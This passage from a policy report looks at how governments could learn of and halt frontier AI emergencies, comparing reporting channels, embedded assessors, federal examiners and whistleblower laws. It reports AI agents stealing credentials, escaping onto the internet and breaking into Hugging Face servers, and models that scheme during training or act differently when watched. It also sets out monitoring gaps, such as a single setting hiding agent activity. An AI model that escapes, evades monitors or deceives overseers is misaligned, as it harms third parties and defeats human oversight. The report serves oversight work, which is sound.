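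O'Brien and colleagues favour a single coordinator so that a developer in a hurry knows whom to call. They considered CISA, the Department of Energy and two parts of the Commerce Department for the role, but found no obvious choice. The coordinator would send each report to a group led by the relevant agency, such as the health department for biological threats. Reports of danger to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the president and the National Security Council. No existing agency is responsible for some dangers, such as a model that copies itself, so the coordinator would have to handle those itself.

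Kolt and colleagues think different agencies might instead receive different kinds of report directly. The information would reach specialists sooner, but the sender would have to classify the danger correctly before knowing much about it. *FLARE-AI* (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that people struggled to identify the right one and often had to report the same thing several times. A single number to call seems better for emergencies.

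If the Pentagon runs the new federal channel, it can offer security and authority. Its independence is more doubtful, because the military also buys frontier AI.

### What to say first, and what can wait

O'Brien and colleagues' suggested report includes a full account of the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, its planned safeguards, and the amount, type and location of the computing power it used for training. This would be useful to an analyst, but a company could take days to compile it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests that later reports cover facts that are hard to establish early, such as how many users were harmed. It leaves open how much causal detail to demand at first.

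For a halt decision, the first report could be limited to what an official needs in the next few hours:

- which model is involved, and where copies of it are running
- what people or monitors observed, and when
- whether the activity is continuing
- what the developer has already stopped
- which outside systems or people may be at risk
- what the developer does not yet know
- the name and number of someone who can answer questions at any hour

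An engineer could fill in this form within half an hour. With less information, such as only a date and a short description, the official could not tell whether there was anything left to stop. Format matters too. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* that CISA revised its form in November to remove duplicate questions and help analysts decide what to read first.

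A short first report will often be wrong, so the rule must also require corrections. Otherwise, officials may go on relying on the first version. Under a staged system like NIS2's, Anthropic would have had fixed dates for revising its July account of the break-ins. But if follow-ups are required too often, engineers will spend time on reports when they should be containing the model.

### Keeping the channel secure and the sender safe

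A report about how a model escaped could help someone repeat the escape. O'Brien and colleagues would keep model architecture, training data and training methods out of reports entirely, because rivals and spies would want these details and officials don't need them for triage.

A frontier model might read an emergency report about itself. Once agents have stolen internal credentials, as OpenAI's did, a developer should not assume that its internal email is private. The emergency line should run on equipment that no AI agent can reach, even if that means using a telephone and a printed list of numbers.

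Emergency notifications can be fast even when they have to be secure. In 1959 the US government set up a system called CRITIC for urgent intelligence. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. By 1979, according to a description from that year, any government official could write a message, and the NSA sent it to all recipients at once, with priority over less urgent traffic. Letting any official write a message removed several layers of approval, while sending every message through the NSA kept some control over what went out.

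The sender also needs legal protection. It risks lawsuits, leaked trade secrets and bad publicity, and Kolt and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours like those in environmental and financial regulation. O'Brien and colleagues point out a risk specific to AI, which is that confirming a dangerous capability can itself be a crime, for example if a tester has to make a controlled drug to check the model's recipe, or prompts the model into revealing nuclear secrets. Without protection, the tester has a good reason to leave the test unfinished or unreported.

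If legal protection for reporting is too broad, a developer could escape responsibility for harm by reporting it. The aviation reporting system avoids this by excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. An AI rule could also limit the protection, by stopping officials from using the report as evidence but leaving victims free to sue over the underlying events. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours first, which seems wise since their effect on AI companies is largely unknown.

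### How many urgent reports would be real?

Real emergencies will be rare among the reports, so even good triage will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a year, of which five are real emergencies. Its staff correctly flag 90% of the emergencies as urgent and wrongly flag 2% of the rest:

- real emergencies flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- other reports flagged: 995 × 0.02 = 19.9
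- share of urgent flags that are real: 4.5 / 24.4 = 18%

If officials ordered a halt on every flag, they would order more than four unnecessary halts for each justified one. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. Officials should therefore respond to an urgent flag with an immediate phone call before deciding whether to halt. If these calls ruled out 90% of the false alarms and wrongly dismissed 5% of the real emergencies, about six cases a year would remain, and 68% of them would be real.

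The workload would be modest, with one urgent flag every 15 days on average. If four specialists spent two days on each, that would take 195 working days of staff time a year, less than one full-time job. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that 15 staff and $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

An office needs more people to cover nights and weekends than to read the reports. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them, so staffing one desk at all times takes just over five people. Two desks, one for someone who understands the models and one for someone who can reach the officials with power to order a halt, would take ten or eleven of the 15 people. Closing outside business hours would save money but delay the response by up to 16 hours on a weekday and more than 60 over a weekend.

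One objection to a wide trigger is that harmless reports will bury the important ones. O'Brien and colleagues raise this concern, citing the difficulties of CyberTipline, the US system for reporting child sexual abuse material online. The table tests the objection under different assumptions. All the rates are invented because AI reporting systems are too new to have produced real ones.

| Situation | Reports a year | Urgent flags | Share that are real | Emergencies missed, out of 5 |
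|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,000 | 24 | 18% | 0.5 |
| More cautious triage (catches 98%, wrongly flags 10%) | 1,000 | 104 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Ten times as many reports, same quality of triage | 10,000 | 204 | 2% | 0.5 |
| Ten times as many reports, tired staff catch only 60% | 10,000 | 203 | 1.5% | 2.0 |
| Narrow trigger that leaves out two of the emergencies | 200 | 7 | 41% | 2.3 |

If the office receives ten times as many reports and triages them equally well, it still catches 4.5 of the five emergencies. It has to make about four urgent calls a week, but if those calls work as well as before, only about 24 cases a year need a full investigation. The objection that more reports hide emergencies does hold for an office that doesn't grow with its workload, because exhausted staff miss things.

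The narrow trigger produces the highest share of real alarms, but it also misses the most emergencies. Hiring more staff can fix an overloaded office, but it cannot uncover an emergency that nobody had to report. This favours a wide trigger with enough funding to staff the office. If that funding isn't available, a narrower trigger may be the better choice, but officials should at least know that it will miss more emergencies.

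Compared with the original example, more cautious triage catches one additional emergency every two and a half years, but produces 200 extra flags for each one. That is worthwhile if a missed emergency could kill thousands of people, but not if it would only lead to some stolen passwords. The threshold for an urgent flag should therefore depend on how bad the suspected event could get as well as how likely it is.

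Developers and officials can also reduce the work of handling notifications without narrowing the criteria for sending them. Companies could send monthly batches of results from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, except when a model escaped the test environment. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving known reporters, such as developers and established testers, an electronic signature that moves their reports up the queue.

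### Practising before an emergency

Drills would be needed to tell whether the office catches 90% of emergencies, because five real cases a year are too few. An office that catches only 70% would still catch all five in about one year out of six. If supervisors slipped 50 realistic mock reports into the queue, an office with a 90% catch rate would flag about 45, and one with a 70% rate about 35.

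Drills should also test the developer. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend simulating detection, response, recovery and reporting. A useful drill would begin when an engineer sees an alert at three on a Sunday morning and end when an official with the power to order a halt understands the problem. Drills that everyone expects and that take place during office hours show only how the system performs under the best conditions.

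Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud companies and government agencies also write down in advance what they would do in a set of scenarios, and file these plans with a public authority. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts, and drills and real incidents would add new scenarios. In such a plan, a developer might promise to cut an escaped agent's network access within ten minutes, and an agency might promise to answer within the hour. Companies may resist, since a written plan limits their freedom to decide later. Mengesha suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act as promised.

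### Why a faster deadline does not find incidents sooner

Every part of this system starts only after someone notices a problem, so a deadline that runs from discovery cannot shorten the time detection takes. For Anthropic's January break-in, even instant notification upon discovery would have cut the time between the event and its disclosure by at most 18%.

Starting the deadline from the event would not solve this. A company that found a six-month-old break-in would already have missed the deadline, so it would have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the break-in would mean admitting a violation.

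Notification can, however, help other companies find their own incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in did this. An office that received such a report in confidence could warn every other developer the same day and tell them what to search for. The company with the original incident would still have to notice it first.

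## Can officials or assessors placed inside the companies close the gap?

When escalation failed at OpenAI in late May 2026, an official or assessor placed inside the company might also have noticed the agents on the open internet and taken them more seriously. The benefit to a government would have depended on who that person worked for.

### Liaisons, examiners and assessors

A liaison is a named person who passes information between the company and the government but does not investigate. The embedded examiner in the first section's example works for the government. An embedded assessor comes from an independent, non-government organisation and has access similar to an employee's.

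| | Liaison | Embedded examiner | Embedded assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **May see** | What the company passes on | What the law lets the agency see | What the agreement with the company allows |
| **Tells first** | A government office | The examiner's own agency | The company |
| **May stop a model** | No | Usually only by asking the agency to order it | No |
| **Can the company end the arrangement?** | Yes, if it is voluntary | No | Yes, within the terms of the agreement |

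Suppose all three had been at OpenAI in late May. The liaison would have heard about the agents only if someone at the company had thought the news worth passing on, and apparently nobody did. A liaison is more useful once a company knows it has an emergency, because both sides then have someone to call who knows the systems and the people. In the week-long example from the first section, a good liaison could shorten the 60 hours the company took to notify the government, but not the 40 hours it took to discover the problem.

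An examiner could have seen the alert, read the team's messages or heard about the agents in a meeting. The examiner could then have phoned the agency without asking the company's lawyers. Someone at the agency would still have had to decide that the matter was serious and find a legal power to act on it.

The assessor would have raised it with the team and then with whoever was responsible for safety. If that person agreed, the company could have stopped the test the same day, sooner than any government could have ordered it. Otherwise, the assessor might have had to wait for the next public report. With quarterly reports, that wait averages six and a half weeks for a finding made at a random time, about as long as the agents took to get from the open internet to Hugging Face's servers.

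An assessor therefore mainly helps the developer learn about its own models. The government benefits only if the developer acts on the assessor's findings or someone passes them on to the government.

### The chief executives' promise and GovAI's plan

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and committed his company to hosting outside evaluators. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), they would have desks, badges and access to training and safety procedures. Anthropic would have no editorial control over their main findings about risks, incidents and the access they received. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support within hours. Ough suggests that the plan might last because it could keep legislators away, but notes that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" safety unit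 in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

Nine days after the essay, GovAI published a detailed plan for such arrangements, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that Altman had also promised evaluators employee-like access, while Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had signalled only general support.

Their best evidence comes from a pilot in March, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The employee found two gaps that could have hidden an incident for months. First, the system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing a single setting removed the label. Second, it missed everything done by subagents, the agents that other agents start. Anthropic fixed the second gap less than 24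 hours after METR found it. METR described the labelling flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Charnock and colleagues organise the plan around seven questions that a developer and its assessors should settle in advance.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Any risk that depends on internal systems | At least agent monitoring, security controls and permissions, and model alignment |
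| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they look? | By invitation, on a schedule, after an event, or unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
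| On what terms? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | A written agreement on all four before work starts |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

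In the first area, monitoring, assessors would check how much agent activity the monitors cover, how accurate they are, and whether someone reviews alerts in time. Coverage can be high overall and still have a serious gap. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic escaped monitoring, but its monitors of models' written reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

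To test security controls, assessors would instruct capable models to try to escape the company's isolated environments. They would also check whether agents can obtain passwords or computing power that their tasks do not require. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment that has included such tests yet, and expect companies to be reluctant because the details would help an attacker.

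Alignment work would include testing versions of a model saved during training. A model may scheme visibly halfway through training and then learn to phrase its reasoning innocuously, so tests of the finished model find nothing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. If an assessor finds such a problem during training, the company can halt before the model has any customers.

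The plan would give assessors access by default. A developer could refuse a request only by giving the assessor a specific reason. It could redact sensitive details from a report but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the assessor would state whether the redactions affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted and when it would carry them out.

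Escalation is the weakest part of the plan for an emergency halt. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to be able to go to a government eventually, but only with serious problems that the board or another oversight body has failed to fix. They doubt that companies will agree even to this while the arrangement is voluntary. Going through the company first makes sense for a faulty monitor that can wait a week for repair, but it could waste days if an agent is already loose on someone else's servers. In an emergency like that, the agreement could let the assessor notify the company and the government at the same time.

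### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

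One of the first results shows that a developer can still withhold much of an assessor's evidence from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR used its right to disclose that this evidence had been redacted. An official who reads the report learns METR's conclusions but cannot check the reasoning, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

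The redactions may well be justified, since Anthropic's rivals can read what is public. But an assessor could send officials a fuller version in confidence, because a government doesn't compete with Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues suggest a largely unredacted report of this kind for serious cases.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations take part, each with its own task:

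- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, and whether anyone would be able to tell.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for success at tasks.
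- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, is working mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each team some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what the evaluation needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers also found the programme much more restrictive than OpenAI had promised. Limited access may be enough to answer a question the company and the assessor have agreed on, but it is less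 likely to turn up something nobody had thought to ask about, like the May message board.

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, also restrict what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. It may use such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but staff conversations are probably the best source on who noticed a problem and what they did about it.

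OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which attackers could exploit. It should not apply to confidential warnings to a government, because it would add to the notification lag.

### Federal examiners

A congressional framework from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would place teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while the models are being built. The framework compares them to bank and nuclear examiners, and to the Pentagon staff who oversee production inside weapons factories.

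The examiners would check each model against a national hazard scale, which NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several security and health agencies would publish within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require its own safeguards. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge an unfamiliar event without an agreed standard for stopping. The scale would help with this problem because an examiner could point to a level instead of arguing about whether the behaviour seemed worrying.

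The framework does not specify whether examiners could stop a model themselves, whom they would call at night, or how quickly their agency would have to answer. The examiners' usefulness in an emergency would depend on these details. US meat inspection is one example of a strong power to stop work. As Charnock and colleagues note, a plant may not slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present, so production stops if the inspector leaves. A comparable AI rule could require an examiner's continuing approval for the riskiest training runs or tests. It would have to cover few activities, because otherwise one examiner's absence could hold up a whole company.

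Federal examiners do not seem close to starting work. The White House still favoured self-policing in September, when an official said that companies worried about their models had "every right, reason and ability" to slow them down (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

### What resident inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. They report to the NRC and can go almost anywhere on the site, but they do not run the reactor, and a formal shutdown order comes from the agency.

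In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had been corroding the lid for years while inspectors were on site. It had eaten through some six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the high-pressure water.

The US Government Accountability Office (2004), in *Nuclear Regulation*, found that NRC inspectors knew of signs of leaks and corrosion but didn't recognise their importance or fully pass the information on. The NRC also regarded the plant's owner as a good performer, so it inspected less and asked fewer questions. Much like OpenAI's staff in May and June, the inspectors had access to the evidence but didn't know what it meant.

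The NRC also had a chance to halt the reactor earlier. Cracks had been found in the lids of similar reactors, and in autumn 2001 NRC staff drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. The company objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made this decision largely to spare the company expense. In 2006 the company admitted that it had also given the NRC false information about its earlier inspections.

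Davis-Besse shows that a government can have people on site, a draft order and the power to issue it, and still not halt operations. But it is one failure among roughly a hundred reactors with resident inspectors, and problems that inspectors catch early rarely become well known, so it does not show that resident inspectors are useless.

### Do bank examiners catch more, or get captured?

Researchers have studied bank supervision more closely, because there are thousands of banks to compare. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) examines what happened after the office that supervised savings institutions in five southern US states moved from Arkansas to Texas in 1983. Most of its supervisory staff left rather than move. With fewer examiners watching them, the institutions took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them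 later failed.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared banks of similar size that got different amounts of attention from supervisors. Supervisors spend more hours on the largest banks in their own district, so a medium-sized bank gets more scrutiny if the other banks in its district are small. The banks with more scrutiny held safer loans, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is some evidence against developers' fear that examiners would slow them down, though it may not carry over to frontier developers, whose business changes far more in a year than a bank's.

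There is also evidence that some supervisors are too lenient. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied US banks that federal and state supervisors examined in turn, and found that federal supervisors were nearly twice as likely to downgrade a bank. State supervisors' leniency seemed to come from concern for the local economy and, to some extent, from having fewer resources. The study found no support for the theory that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. This suggests that banning officials from later joining the companies they supervised may do less than people expect. A national government that sees its AI companies as an economic asset could be lenient out of the same concern for the economy.

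These studies measure how much supervisory attention banks receive and from whom, but not whether examiners are permanently based at the bank. They support having more supervision but don't show whether working on site makes examiners better at finding problems or more sympathetic to the bank.

Examiners placed inside a company can still miss problems in the units they don't monitor. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades by one of its units. The bank had about 110 federal examiners on site, but the New York Times reported that none of them worked in that unit. An AI examiner assigned to the team preparing a product for release could similarly miss what an agent was doing in a training run.

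### Company employees who work for the regulator

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, instead lets some employees of aircraft makers approve designs on its behalf. These delegates understand the aircraft better than most officials could, but their employer pays them. For AI, this would mean giving some of a developer's engineers a legal duty to act for the government.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of letting a company appoint and manage its own assessors. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings made new software push the nose down. Boeing's delegates had the knowledge that an outside examiner lacks, but a US House committee's investigation (2020) found cases in which they had failed to pass important safety information to the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the delegates who answered reported undue pressure.

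In 2020, Congress kept the delegates but gave the FAA more say over who could serve and set penalties for managers who interfered with a delegate's work. A delegate at an AI developer would need at least that much protection, and probably a way to reach someone in government without going through company managers. Even then, it seems unwise to rely on delegates alone for a decision that could take their employer's main product off the market.

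### Friends, secrets and a shortage of experts

Critics expect AI assessors to become lenient too. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

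Assessors and developers know each other well. Curi reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that the board appointment came after the investigation ended. Because the field is small, a rule excluding everyone with such connections would exclude most of the people able to do the work.

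Charnock and colleagues therefore propose disclosing such ties, rotating staff, and having staff based outside the company review the findings. Rotation is disruptive because each newcomer has to learn the systems. Outside review seems less disruptive, and would also help with honest mistakes like the one at Davis-Besse, where people on site had grown used to the warning signs.

Models might also behave differently for insiders. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce found models' answers were slightly more cautious when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. An assessor using a staff account could therefore see more cautious behavior than other users do. Assessors could avoid this problem by reading records of the model's ordinary work, but those records would not reveal dangers that have yet to appear.

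Developers worry that assessors could cause leaks. An assessor might overhear a research idea worth millions to a rival, or an assessor's stolen laptop might expose the company's secrets. Other industries manage comparable risks. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its team works in a lockable room and can read the bank's systems but not change them. Senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that an assessor under such restrictions may be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who can often leave for a competitor.

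Government examiners would increase the risk of espionage, because a team with full access to every leading developer would be one of the best targets for foreign spies. The safest arrangement is probably for examiners to work on the company's machines and send out only what a halt decision requires, so that model weights never need to leave the building.

Finding enough qualified people may be harder than keeping secrets. The six companies that signed the White House Accord would need 12 examiners at the NRC's minimum of two per site, or 660 at JPMorgan's level. The right number is probably much closer to the low end at first, since few people have the skills and many of them can earn more by building models. But a small team cannot read much. Anthropic's September search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and six people who each read 50 per working day would need about 120 years to read them.

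Examiners will therefore depend on automated tools, often the developer's own, and on talking to staff. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. A few examiners could do a lot by testing whether the monitors work, sitting in on incident meetings, and asking engineers what worries them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded work may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

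### When the government has a desk in the building

An examiner with full access could also serve political ends. Officials might look for evidence against a company that had criticised the administration, press it to change what its models say about politics, or pass its plans to a favoured competitor. In banking, critics accused US examiners of using a vague category called "reputation risk" to push banks into dropping unpopular but law-abiding customers. In 2025 the main regulator of national banks stopped examining banks for it.

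*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* addresses this objection by limiting examiners to national security and excluding content moderation and business decisions. The limit is useful but may not be enough, because officials could interpret "national security" broadly. It would help to log every file an examiner opens, let the company challenge requests before a judge, and bar other agencies from using the information for other purposes. Such challenges should not delay access during an emergency, so a court would have to hear them afterwards. Independent assessors are safer because they do not answer to a president, but they cannot compel a company to show them anything.

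Placing an examiner inside a company also exposes the government to blame for dangers it knew about. Before the examiner arrives, officials can say that the company never told them about a danger, but afterwards a later inquiry may cite every alert the examiner saw and did not act on. The legal risk is smaller than the political one, at least in the United States. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the government could not be sued over how regulators had supervised a failing savings bank, because their decisions involved policy judgement.

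Fear of blame could make officials halt too readily, or make them prefer not to know. The 737 MAX case suggests that it is also common for officials to know about a danger and wait. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

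An examiner scheme would therefore need a rule for the agency as well as for the company. The rule could require a named official to decide whether to order a halt within a few hours of an examiner's urgent warning, and to write down the reasons. A written refusal would make that official accountable for waiting and give the examiner specific reasons to challenge if the danger grew.

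## Who else can warn a government?

An embedded assessor sees what the company has agreed to show. Officials can also learn of a danger from people who don't need the company's agreement to speak: its employees, government testers, victims, customers, rivals, and researchers who search public data. Employees usually know the most and have the most to lose by talking.

### Employees who doubt their own models

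In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. They said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

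No public sign suggests that any of these people had made a formal report to a government. An official who read the article would have learned that well-informed people were worried, but not which model to halt or what it had done. The number of sources is also weaker evidence than it seems, because colleagues see the same test results and hear each other's fears. Even so, almost nobody else could examine the models they were describing.

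Money and contracts may help explain why people with such worries don't go to regulators. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused in 2024 to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares, though OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

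Newer rules are meant to fix this. The table compares a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two rules that are in force.

| | California (SB 53) | EU AI Office channel | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may report** | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only about breaches of the law | People with a professional connection to the developer, including contractors and shareholders | Employees; a later version adds contractors |
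| **About what** | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Suspected breaches of the AI Act and other harmful practices | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of the law |
| **To whom** | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company | The AI Office, anonymously if they wish | The government or the company |
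| **Protection** | No retaliation, and no contracts that forbid reporting | No retaliation, if EU law governs the person's contract | No retaliation, and no contracts signed in advance that force disputes into private arbitration |
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Open since November 2025; protection from retaliation since August 2026 | Still before Congress in August 2026 |

### What California's law protects

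*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that SB 53 does not require a company to report a serious danger that has not yet caused harm, but allows the employees responsible for such risks to report it.

The law also helps employees prove retaliation. An employee need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Without these rules, motives are hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies.

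The threshold for a protected warning is high. An OpenAI engineer who wanted to report the agents on the open internet in late May would have had to judge whether they might cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. LawAI worries that this will deter people, since the harm from a new kind of risk is hard to estimate. By comparison, New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Reporting a breach of the law may be easier, because any employee in California can tell the authorities that a large developer has broken its own published safety framework or made misleading statements about it.

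LawAI identifies other gaps. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although developers rely on both for safety testing. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. An employee's own lawsuit is probably a bigger deterrent. The law also does not explicitly protect disclosure to the public, so Mills's sources chose a route with little legal protection.

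A protected report may still reach an office that can do little with it. Employees' warnings about catastrophic risk go to the attorney general, who has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. Companies' incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which lacks clear power to make a company change its behaviour. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The attorney general may forward a report to the governor or the federal government, but that adds a step in an emergency.

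SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share the reports with its directors at least once a quarter. This process is slow, but OpenAI's leaders might eventually have learned about the message board through it.

### Writing to Brussels, and waiting for Washington

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* makes it easier for a source to stay anonymous. It gives each person a secure inbox through which officials can ask further questions without learning the source's identity. This helps with triage, because an anonymous letter usually leaves officials with questions and no way to reach the sender.

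The AI Act whistleblower tool is too slow for an emergency. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within 14 whether the matter falls under its authority, and gives feedback in three to six months. The monitoring alert at OpenAI on 27 June came 14 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. An engineer who had written to the AI Office on the day of the alert might still have been waiting to hear whether the matter fell under its authority when the attack started.

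After that, the office may want to talk to the company before using its powers of compulsion. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues".

The EU rules also protect most employees of the leading American developers less than the table suggests. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, says that protection from retaliation covers people whose contracts are under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can report to the EU, but if the employer finds out, the engineer may have to seek protection through a separate procedure at the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

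The federal bill would help that engineer most. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers reports of security vulnerabilities as well as violations. It uses a "substantial and specific danger" standard that has protected federal employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read this standard as requiring a catastrophe. They imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that person.

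The bill has support but has moved slowly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that back it. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a bill-tracking page, showed no action by June 2026 beyond the bill's referral to a Senate committee in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The amendment had still not received a vote in August.

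### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, run frontier models themselves, so they can report what they saw to a minister or an agency the same day, with supporting logs. The UK institute learned of Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions before Anthropic did because it was running the model itself.

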